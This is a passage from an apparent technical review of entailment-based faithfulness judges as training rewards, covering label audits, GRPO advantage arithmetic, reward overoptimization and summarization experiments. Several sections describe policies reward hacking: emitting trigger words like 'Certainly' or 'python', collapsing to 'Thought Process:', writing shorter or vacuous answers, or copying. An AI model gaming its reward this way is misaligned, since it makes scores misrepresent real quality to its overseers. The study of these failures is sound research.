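Seo and colleagues audited 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged each example, and three further language-model checks assessed the reasoning behind any verdict that contradicted the human label. People reviewed the 344 examples that remained and found that 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of the whole sample) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). In one ambiguous case, a judge had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. The models had made a clear mistake in only the remaining 68.

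These rates don't apply directly to the full datasets. Before the audit, the researchers removed about 42% of the examples because a language model classified the claim as impossible to verify on its own, and then they balanced the two labels. The audit may also favor judges that resemble the four models, because it could not detect a wrong label that matched all four models' verdicts, and every correction changed a label to match a model's verdict.

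### What wrong labels do to a ranking

Random labelling mistakes squeeze the scores together. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, a judge with true accuracy $a$ has an expected measured accuracy of

$$a' = (1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon(1-a).$$

With 6.7% of labels wrong, judges with true accuracies of 90% and 85% would score 84.6% and 80.3%. The better judge still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.3, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance.

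Wrong labels distort scores more in lopsided datasets. The CNN test set has 501 claims labelled supported and only 57 labelled unsupported. If 29 of those 57 are really supported, a perfect judge would accept all 501 claims labelled supported but reject only 28 of the 57, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. This is plausible because, after corrections and removals, the number of unsupported claims in the audit's samples fell from 47 to 21 for CNN and from 50 to 29 for ExpertQA. Wrong labels may therefore explain part of the plateau on both datasets.

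Annotation mistakes that follow a pattern can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose annotators wrongly reject every claim that requires some background knowledge, and such claims make up 10% of a dataset. Judge A gets all of these claims right and 90% of the others, so its true accuracy is 91%, but it scores only 81% against the annotators' labels. Judge B makes the annotators' mistake every time and gets 88% of the other claims right, so its true accuracy is 79%, but it scores 89%.

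The audit changed some rankings. MiniCheck-7B was second of nine judges before the corrections and fifth afterwards, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. On the ambiguous examples alone, o1 had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 9.4, compared with 30.9 for MiniCheck. o1's score was so low partly because the audit had selected examples where language models disagreed with the label.

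### Faults that shrank and faults that remain

Newer judges handle sentences with several facts much better. Splitting claims into single facts raised GPT-4's average by only 0.3 points in Tang and colleagues' tests and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4. Newer judges also depend less on tuned thresholds. When one fixed threshold replaced those tuned for each dataset, SummaC-Conv's score fell by 9.2 points and MiniCheck's by 0.4. Mujahid and colleagues found that harmless rewording also had little effect on MiniCheck-7B in tests on long documents.

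Whole summaries are still difficult for newer judges. GauntletScore includes two decision models, and Hobbs and Hinson also tested each one separately. On the CNN summaries, which run to several sentences, the better model caught 21 of the 57 claims labelled unsupported, while the full system caught 33. The full system was right about 15 summaries that this model got wrong, eight of them because the system read the summary one sentence at a time and found a single wrong detail. In 2021, SummaC's developers had recommended splitting summaries for much the same reason.

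Strict checking also brings back the old problem of rejecting fair paraphrases. GauntletScore accepts 71% of the supported Wikipedia claims, compared with 88% for the same decision model alone. On the heavily reworded BBC summaries, the figures are 65% and 77%. Complex reasoning also remains hard for small judges. On CoverBench, which includes tables and other structured data, MiniCheck-7B had a macro-F1 of 59.3 in Seo and colleagues' tests, compared with 75.1 for o1 with worked examples. Training a similar model on 25,000 synthetic examples that require several steps raised its score from 58.5 to 66.0.

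Prompted judges have faults of their own, and in other grading tasks some have given credit to responses with no content. The older classifiers are also still useful. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) measured how consistently scores fell as answers accumulated errors. The rank correlation was −0.79 when a small prompted model did the judging and −0.96 when a larger model only split the text and an NLI classifier gave the verdicts. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed in size.

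### What a judge costs

The most accurate judge is often too expensive to use as a reward. Checking 13,000 claims cost Tang and colleagues $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck. In Si and colleagues' tests, checking 1,200 claims cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and $0.10 with FaithLens. The two models had nearly the same average macro-F1 on a cleaned set of twelve datasets, 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 86.4 for FaithLens.

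Training multiplies these costs. A short biography can require at least 130 checks if each fact is compared with five documents. If a policy writes eight biographies for each of 10,000 prompts, the checks would cost about $130,000 at the GPT-5.2 rate and less than $900 at the FaithLens rate. Larger models are also slower, and each round of training has to wait for its scores. Small judges are therefore likely to remain in use as rewards, along with any faults they still have.

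### Whether the remaining errors are random

Judges with similar average accuracy can make different kinds of errors. In Hobbs and Hinson's sample of 2,992 claims, the two decision models accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. The frontier model had nearly the same balanced accuracy but was stricter, accepting 79.7% of supported claims and catching 79.5% of unsupported ones. Used as a reward, either decision model would accept about a third of unsupported claims.

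Training a judge can also push its errors in one direction. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a detector that marks unsupported passages. The detector earned the full reward for returning an empty list when a text had no errors, but it had to mark the right words to earn a reward when there were errors. It increasingly reported nothing, so its precision stayed high but its recall fell. The researchers then halved the weight of error-free texts in training, and average recall rose from 47.3% to 51.2%.

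GPT-5 had the opposite tendency on the same task, with 71.2% recall and 30.0% precision. Some of its apparent false alarms may come from marking longer passages than the annotators did. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) compared individual annotators' markings with the combined markings of their colleagues. The average score was 0.07 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.75 when a shorter marking inside a longer one counted as correct.

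Different judges also tend to fail on the same texts. MiniCheck's accuracy is usually 73% to 75%, but it fell to 55% or less on the FaithBench summaries, which were selected using five other detectors. If MiniCheck's errors were unrelated to theirs, its accuracy should have stayed near its usual level. Some of these summaries are hard for people too, and doubtful labels account for part of the drop.

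Better average accuracy therefore does not show that the remaining errors are random. The newer judges have reduced several of the old faults, so a policy trained with them as the reward may have fewer to exploit. LLM-AggreFact cannot measure how many remain, because it excludes claims with artificially inserted errors. A judge could rank first on that benchmark and still give a high score to a fragment such as "The document discusses".

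## How a judge's errors become training incentives

A policy learns to write a fragment such as "The document discusses" only if training makes the fragment more probable than what the policy would otherwise have written. Whether this happens depends on the judge's mistakes and on how the training algorithm turns scores into changes in the policy. GRPO, the group-based algorithm that Si and Su used to train judges, is also commonly used to train policies.

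### Four answers to one question

In GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and a judge scores each one. If the scores are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Every word in an answer receives the same advantage.

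Suppose the reward is the share of sentences that the judge accepts as supported, and the policy writes these four answers:

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sentences, nine supported | 0.9 | 0 |
| Three safe sentences, all supported | 1.0 | +0.82 |
| Every sentence copied from the source | 1.0 | +0.82 |
| Ten sentences, seven supported | 0.7 | −1.63 |

The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.12. The first answer has three times as many supported sentences as the second, but its score equals the group's mean, so it gets no reinforcement. Training makes the whole last answer less probable, including its seven supported sentences. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ would give 0.71 and −1.41 without changing the ranking.

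The first answer does worse once the policy improves. If another safe answer scoring 1.0 replaces the last one, the mean rises to 0.975 and the first answer's advantage drops to −1.73. Scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1 would give the same advantages as 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap. A small bias in the judge can therefore have a large effect on the advantages when the answers are otherwise equally good.

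In real answers, this signal only weakly separates informative sentences from copied or vacuous ones. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers per question from four untrained policies and calculated which sentences GRPO would reinforce. They called a sentence vacuous if the judge accepted it with only the question as evidence. An example is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Among the sentences whose probability would change, GRPO would raise the probability of 75.5% of those that were supported, informative and in the model's own words, 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

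### Only comparisons within a prompt count

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrote the GRPO update as an average over pairs of answers. Without the division by the standard deviation, which some variants of GRPO leave out, the update for a prompt $x$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i - r_j)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big).$$

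For each pair of answers, training shifts probability from the lower-scoring answer to the higher-scoring one, in proportion to the difference in score. In the example, the ten-sentence answer with nine supported sentences scores 0.1 below two answers and 0.2 above another. These differences cancel, so its advantage is zero.

Anything that changes all the scores for a prompt by the same amount cancels out, so training on a difficult article can still go well even if the judge gives every answer about it a low score. Pairwise consistency is therefore more informative about a reward than accuracy across documents. BARTScore was good at ordering minimal pairs, so it could be a better reward than its low AUC suggests.

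Minimal pairs are still only a stand-in for the answers a policy writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define a reward's accuracy as the share of answer pairs for the same prompt that it ranks correctly. They warn that accuracy measured on existing benchmarks can mislead, because training applies the reward only to the current policy's answers.

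Razin and colleagues also proved that a policy can learn very slowly from a reward that orders every pair of answers correctly, if the reward gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores helps when the differences are small, but not when the scores are tied, because every advantage is then zero. All-or-nothing rewards produce many ties. With such a reward, a judge that accepts 95% of supported facts passes only 17% of faithful biographies with 35 facts. About 23% of groups of eight such biographies therefore contain none that passes, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. A faithful biography with ten facts passes 60% of the time, so the reward favors writing less even if the policy never makes a mistake.

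### Random errors and errors with a pattern

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the prompt or the answer, such as a phrase or a format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of imperfect reward checkers and concluded that whether errors are random or systematic matters more than the error rate.

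For random errors the arithmetic is simple. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a yes-or-no judge accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If $r^*$ is the correct reward, 0 or 1, the average reward from the judge is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*.$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the factor $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. The two decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's test accepted about 89% of supported claims and 33% of unsupported ones, so their $J$ is 0.56. If their errors were random, a policy rewarded claim by claim would receive a little over half of the correct signal but would still move in the right direction.

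Experiments mostly agree. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, and random errors can lower the final result when training has a fixed length or a KL penalty.

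An entailment judge usually gives the same text the same score, so most of its errors are repeatable. Some of them still act like noise in training. If the judge confuses two people called Ann Jansson, for example, the mistake affects a few prompts and the policy cannot use it elsewhere. The policy can exploit a preference for copied sentences much more widely, because it can copy whenever a prompt comes with a source.

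In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with that word and mostly continued to reason correctly, but its accuracy levelled off too low. When the accepted word was "python", the policy wrote code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker.

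To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage, under the perfect checker, of the answers that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \operatorname{avg}\big\{A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\big\},$$

where $t$ is the trigger and $A^*$ the advantage based on correct rewards. When a trigger was common at the start and $C(t)$ was negative, training collapsed. When $C(t)$ was positive, accuracy tended to level off early. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappeared. By this reasoning, a judge's preference for copying should cause a plateau, since copied sentences are usually faithful. The score would remain high, but the policy would stop getting better at writing supported sentences of its own.

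Wrong rejections did less damage. In one test the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Its arithmetic was just as good in Chinese, so the switch only delayed learning. A policy whose judge rejects fair paraphrases can avoid rejection by copying the source, but it then loses the ability to condense and combine, which made paraphrase useful.

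A judge's overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The second checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a worse policy. In a similar example from Gupta and Joshi, a much more accurate checker for mathematics answers improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Their evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

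### When a higher score means a worse answer

Training against a biased reward can improve a policy at first and make it worse later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimized a policy against each proxy. As the proxy's score rose, the gold score also rose, then fell in a later stage called overoptimization.

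If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the decline began later. More training data also helped, but a larger policy reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

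Random error alone would not produce such a decline. Suppose the proxy equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that only a share

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

of any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. Some of it is always real, however, so the gold score could never fall. The decline therefore means that either the noise was not of this simple kind or the proxy's errors were related to the quality of the answers.

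Later work extends these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to the formula. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

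$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling set by the data by only about 22%. The theory also assumes that the labels reflect true quality, apart from noise. Adding more labels with the same bias would not remove it.

Neither law comes from an entailment judge, so we can't use them to predict where the peak would be for one. But they suggest that late in training, a rising reward is weak evidence of progress.

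### What a KL penalty can prevent

The usual defence against a model exploiting the judge's errors is a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without it, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a stronger limit in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful. It only has to produce an occasional answer that the reward enormously overrates.

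This theorem does not apply to most entailment rewards, because they have an upper limit. A probability or a share of supported sentences cannot exceed 1, and the logarithm of a probability, which Roit and colleagues used, cannot exceed 0. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty leads to ever better answers, but they assume that errors are independent of quality. In their counterexample, the reward is correct on average at every level of quality but noisy only for middling answers, so the very highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers. Entailment judges' errors are not independent either, since they vary with copying, length and wording.

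A bounded reward creates a different problem, because a policy can reach the maximum while staying close to the original model. Suppose 1% of the original model's answers are short, safe and certain to score 1.0. A policy that writes only these answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6, from the original model. That is less than the 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 answers, a standard method in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

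A bad habit can also spread despite the penalty. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows from this that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when this factor is higher on average among the original model's answers that contain it than among those that don't. For example, suppose a stock remark adds 0.1 to the reward, the answers are otherwise alike, and $\beta$ is 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. A remark that appeared in 1% of answers would then appear in 11%, and one that appeared in 10% would appear in 58%. GRPO also rescales the rewards, so the figures in a real run would differ.

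### Five predictions

The following predictions are inferences from the metrics' record. They apply to a policy whose reward is the average support for its sentences or claims, with nothing added for coverage, length or original wording.

1. Answers will become shorter or lose details. The usual scoring rules do not penalize deleting a sentence, and every additional claim is another chance of rejection. A lower word count would not be enough to confirm this, because the policy might only be cutting padding. The prediction is wrong if the reward rises while answers keep as many supported facts as before.

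2. Copying will increase. Older metrics tracked copying more closely than faithfulness, and real differences in reliability point the same way. In human labels that Pham and colleagues analysed, 12.2% of sentences in a model's own words were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the rates of support for copied sentences and for the model's own, the reward is $s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$. With these figures, raising the copied share from 40% to 70% adds about 0.03, which is enough to decide a comparison between similar answers. A rising reward with no increase in copying would count against the prediction.

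3. Empty or very general claims will become more common. Four metrics gave high scores to phrases with no content. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as the judge in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted them. The prediction does not cover general conclusions about a long document, which several metrics scored lower than specific details. It covers claims that one passage, or the question alone, is enough to support. To refute it, one would have to find that the share of vacuous sentences stays level or falls as the reward rises.

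4. Errors that the judge cannot detect will survive. As Ma and colleagues found, metrics have more trouble with errors built from the article's own material. In one such error, an annotator changed the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million, using a number that the article gives for the weight in kilograms. If two answers differ only in an error the judge misses, their scores are equal and training has no reason to prefer the correct one. Suppose a policy makes six detectable and four undetectable errors per hundred sentences, and training removes five of the detectable ones. The total falls by half, but undetectable errors go from 40% of the total to 80%. Testing this requires human readers or a held-out evaluator, a judge that played no part in the reward, and they should look only at sentences the policy wrote itself, since copying also removes errors. The prediction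 fails if both kinds of error decline at the same rate.

5. Answers that combine scattered evidence will become less common. Scorers that keep only the best-matching excerpt tend to give a low score to a correct claim that needs two passages. The policy can avoid the loss by making two separate statements or by leaving out the connection. This is the least certain of the five, because a judge that reads the whole source may not have the fault. It would be wrong for a given judge if the share of correct claims that depend on two or more passages held steady during training.

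A single run need not confirm all of the first three predictions. An answer made entirely of copied sentences already scores 1.0, so the policy has little reason to shorten it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how optimization shifts to the remaining biases when developers remove only one from a reward, because the features that raise the score tend to be correlated. A penalty for copying could therefore produce shorter or emptier answers, and a minimum length could produce more copying. The clearest evidence against all three predictions would be a run with no correction for these shortcuts in which the reward rises and the policy writes at least as many informative, supported sentences of its own as before.

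## Summarizers trained on an entailment reward

Researchers began training summarizers on entailment scores in 2018, a year before Falke and colleagues tested entailment models for ranking summaries. Roit and colleagues ran the most thoroughly documented experiment. It included human ratings and an inspection of individual summaries, so it can test several of the five predictions.

### Rewards that used a reference summary

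In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) used the human-written reference summary as the premise and each sentence of the generated summary as a hypothesis, then averaged the entailment probabilities. They also tried the whole article as the premise, but this worked less well, probably because their entailment model had never seen such long premises. To correct for the misleadingly high scores of very short sentences, they multiplied the average by the length of the generated summary divided by the length of the reference.

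That factor has no upper limit. An output as long as the reference with an average probability of 0.3 earns 0.3, while one twice as long with an average of 0.2 earns 0.4. In practice the reward had little effect. The average entailment score on news articles was 27.2% after ordinary training and 29.0% with the reward. Copying did not increase, since the share of new four-word sequences rose from 8.8% to 10.3%.

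Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Ensure the Correctness of the Summary*, shortened single sentences into headlines, and their reward did consult the source. If $e(x,y)$ is the probability that source $x$ entails output $y$, and $y^*$ is the reference, the reward is

$$s(x,y,y^*) = \min\{e(x,y),\, e(x,y^*)\}.$$

The reference only caps the reward, so an output gets nothing extra for being better supported than the reference. Li and colleagues trained their main system to reproduce altered versions of the reference, sampled to favor those with a high reward, rather than using reinforcement learning. They also trained part of the model to recognize entailment. With both additions, the share of headlines that human graders called correct rose from 69.4% to 74.2%.

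One of their examples shows the weakness of such a reward. In the source, a New York taxi driver never thought of keeping the diamond rings he found in a suitcase in his trunk. The trained model reduced this to someone finding diamond rings in a suitcase. The source entails that summary, but the summary leaves out the driver and his honesty. Li and colleagues suggested adding a reward for word overlap with the reference.

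### A judge that reads only the article

Roit and colleagues removed the reference from the reward. Their judge was T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, which they used in a version trained on a collection of deliberately difficult entailment examples. For each article and summary, it answers "1" for entailment or "0" for anything else. If $p(x,y)$ is the probability of "1", the total reward for a summary is

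$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log p(x,y) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The entailment term is added only at the marker that ends the summary, because the judge is designed to score complete texts. A second network learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished summary, which helps the algorithm assign credit to individual words. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the entailment term and the other term, the KL penalty. Roit and colleagues trained one policy with a light penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) and one with a heavier penalty ($\alpha = 0.2$). The first policy also sampled its words more randomly, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference between them.

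The data came from XSum, the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. It uses the opening sentence of each of about 200,000 articles as the summary and the rest as the source. The policy was another T5-XXL model, first trained to reproduce those opening sentences, and that supervised model was the main baseline. A second baseline, "Filtered", was trained only on the 60% of training examples that the judge accepted. A third was trained on all the examples, with a phrase before each article indicating the judge's verdict. At test time, this phrase was always the one for an entailed summary.

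For 100 articles, three raters per summary answered yes-or-no questions. They judged whether the article supported everything in the summary, whether the summary captured the main idea, and whether it left out inessential details. The instructions told them to answer "no" for even a slight fault. The results, in percent except for length, were:

| Summaries | Judge accepts | Raters: supported | Raters: main idea | Raters: concise | Length in words |
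|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Filtered | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| Heavier penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| Light penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |
| Journalists' own | – | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 | – |

The light-penalty policy doubled the share of summaries that raters judged fully supported. Filtering the training data with the same judge gained only four points, so reinforcement learning made much better use of the judge. Q², which was not part of the reward, also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the journalists' sentences, fell from 45.3 to 41.8, but raters found those sentences the least faithful of all.

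The published margins of error, about five or six points, were calculated as if the three ratings of each summary were independent. Counting each summary once would widen them to nearly ten points. The light-penalty policy's gain of 29 points would still be far too large to be due to chance, but the heavier-penalty policy's gain of 12 is less certain.

### Errors that the judge accepted

The judge accepted almost 95% of the light-penalty policy's summaries, while the raters found only 57% fully supported. The judge had overstated faithfulness by almost as much before training. Its acceptance rate then rose by 30.7 points and the raters' by 29.3, so anyone relying on the judge alone would have greatly overestimated how faithful the summaries were, but would have been about right on how much they had improved.

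The two sets of figures also give a rough test of the fourth prediction, that errors the judge cannot detect will survive. Suppose the judge accepted every summary that the raters found supported. The summaries then fall into three groups, in percent:

| Summaries | Judge rejects | Judge accepts, raters do not | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 36.1 | 36.6 | 27.3 |
| Heavier penalty | 16.8 | 44.2 | 39.0 |
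| Light penalty | 5.3 | 38.1 | 56.6 |

Training removed most of the errors the judge could detect and left the rest about as common as before. The judge missed half of the unfaithful summaries at the start and 88% at the end. This pattern is close to the predicted one, although the calculation is approximate because the judge scored the whole test set and the raters covered only 100 articles. Some of the middle group may also reflect the raters' stricter standard.

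The raters also marked the phrases they objected to. By majority vote, 39 of the light-penalty policy's 100 summaries lacked full support. In 28 of these, the problem was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role that the article never gave. For example, one article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. Five others contradicted the article, and five contained major inventions.

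The judge had accepted most of the small additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that it sometimes relied on facts learned in training instead of the article, as GPT-4o-mini did with rewritten encyclopedia articles. If so, the reward cannot teach a policy to leave out a true but unsupported job title, because the judge accepts it. This result differs slightly from those for older metrics. Ma and colleagues had found additions easier to detect than errors built from the article's own words, but here additions were the errors that remained. A large judge that has learned many facts may miss different errors than a small one that matches words.

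### Shorter summaries and lost details

Roit and colleagues examined how the policy with the heavier penalty gained its reward by following its summaries of 200 articles through training. They inspected 60 cases in which the judge's verdict changed between consecutive checkpoints, mostly from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the new summary dropped a detail, such as a time, place or reason. In 13, it replaced something specific with a broader description, such as saying that two astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The main claim changed in 16 cases and a participant or other element in 8, with some summaries counted more than once.

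These counts show what changed, but not always why the judge's verdict changed. In one example, police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park. The later version omitted the suspected crime but also changed the boy's age from three to four. Either change could have affected that verdict.

The first prediction was that answers would become shorter or lose details, and both happened. The light-penalty policy's summaries were 18% shorter than the supervised model's. Many of the deleted details were probably unsupported, since the supervised model had learned from opening sentences that often contain information missing from the rest of the article. Raters also found the main idea more often in the shorter summaries, which is evidence against the third prediction, that empty claims would spread. But the study does not show whether the policy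 kept as many supported facts as before, because raters were not asked whether a useful secondary detail was missing, and the question on conciseness favored summaries that left such details out.

The smallest policy is a clearer case of reward hacking. Roit and colleagues ran the heavier-penalty training with models of 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Average summary length changed only slightly for the two larger models, but the smallest ended up writing summaries half as long as the references. They suggest that a larger policy can score well on entailment without losing its other skills. A larger starting model may also assign a lower probability to an uninformative summary, which would make the KL penalty more effective.

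Size may not be the whole explanation, because all three models used the same settings, and the main search for those settings used the largest model. A small model can improve without collapsing. In the paper's main results, a model of the smallest size averaged 17.7 words per summary, about three fewer than its supervised version, and the share of summaries the judge accepted still rose from 52.4% to 79.9%.

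### Why copying barely rose

The second prediction fared worse. The policy used more of the article's vocabulary without copying whole phrases. Under the light penalty, the share of the summary's words that also appear in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, partly because the summaries contained fewer invented names and terms. Density, the average length of copied passages, rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, and stayed below the 1.21 and 1.42 of CLIFF and FactPegasus, two earlier systems designed for faithfulness.

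The task discourages copying. An XSum summary has to compress an article into one sentence, and the journalist's opening sentence, which did this best, is not in the source. The supervised model had learned to write freely, so it rarely produced a copied passage that training on the reward could reinforce. The judge also scored each summary against the whole article, so a summary that combined several sentences did not need to match any single one.

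The form of the reward probably mattered too. With this reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ that raises or lowers a summary's original probability becomes

$$p(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

When $\alpha = 0.1$, the exponent is 9. Suppose a copied summary has an entailment probability of 0.99, a fair paraphrase 0.95 and a doubtful summary 0.5. If all three were equally likely at first, the copied one ends up 1.45 times as likely as the paraphrase, and the paraphrase more than 300 times as likely as the doubtful one. This reward therefore strongly discourages summaries with low entailment probabilities but only slightly favours copying. Under GRPO, by contrast, the gap of 0.04 between the copy and the paraphrase can determine which one training reinforces.

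Other evidence points to the KL penalty. In a GRPO experiment on question answering, Pham and colleagues found that copying nearly doubled without a KL penalty and stayed at its original level with one. Roit and colleagues never trained without the penalty. Their 24 main runs used values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, and the light-penalty policy was already at the lower end of that range.

They also tried Reddit posts with short summaries, where the supervised model copied much more. Density rose from 3.86 to 4.14, but the judge had already accepted 94.1% of the summaries before training, so the reward had little room to rise. When the same policy summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles, its density was slightly lower than the supervised model's (5.3 compared with 5.5). The prediction that copying will increase therefore needs a condition. Copying becomes a problem when the starting model already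 copies fairly often, the reward still has room to rise, and little constrains the policy.

### Later rewards with more than one part

Most later work rewards other qualities along with faithfulness. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with the metric UniEval, which scores consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. With UniEval as the only reward, summary length collapsed, even though relevance was part of the score. The researchers blame instability in GRPO, though a metric that scores short texts higher would have the same effect.

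Their remedy compares how strongly a summary compresses its article with how strongly human summaries do. If $x$ is the difference between the two compression ratios, the added reward is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (x/16)^2}.$$

A difference of 4 reduces this reward by about 6%, and a difference of 16 halves it. The final system, which also combined the rewards in a new way, raised the consistency score on news articles from 0.82 to 0.93. UniEval provided both the reward and the evaluation, so the result doesn't show whether the summaries became more faithful or only better at scoring well on UniEval.

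In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) evaluated their policy with a different model from the one in the reward. They trained the policy to summarize chat conversations, with rewards for similarity to a reference, suitable length and a score from a language-model judge. The judge's score was weighted 40% for covering the key information, 30% for understanding what the speakers implied, 20% for faithfulness and 10% for conciseness. Adding this score to the other rewards raised the share of supported claims, as measured by the separate model, from 68.5% to 83.5%, while ROUGE-1 fell by one point. No people rated the summaries. The policy may have gained partly by making fewer claims, but the rewards for coverage and length make that less likely.

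The opposite mistake is to reward only usefulness. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep a running summary of a long document or conversation, and rewarded it for how well the summary predicted information needed later. They argue that this reward alone encourages the model to invent plausible text that points to the right answer, so they added a term that ties each new summary to the material it came from. The usefulness reward prevents empty summaries, which would predict nothing.

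### Learning from pairs of summaries

Another approach uses the score to select training pairs rather than directly as a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had a model write two similar summaries of each article. They scored the summaries for faithfulness with two metrics, SummaC-Conv and one based on sentence embeddings, and kept only the pairs in which the same summary scored higher on both.

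Keeping only the pairs on which weak metrics agree can make the metrics much more useful. If two metrics each order 70% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 58% of the pairs and are right about 84% of those. On XSum the two metrics agreed on 63% to 71% of pairs, so they were either more accurate than this or shared some of their mistakes. Training BART, an older summarizer, on the filtered pairs raised its AlignScore from 61.9 to 86.6, compared with 78.5 without the filter. Newer models started higher and gained less, with a LLaMA model rising from 86.1 to 88.7 and a DeepSeek model from 82.5 to 83.2.

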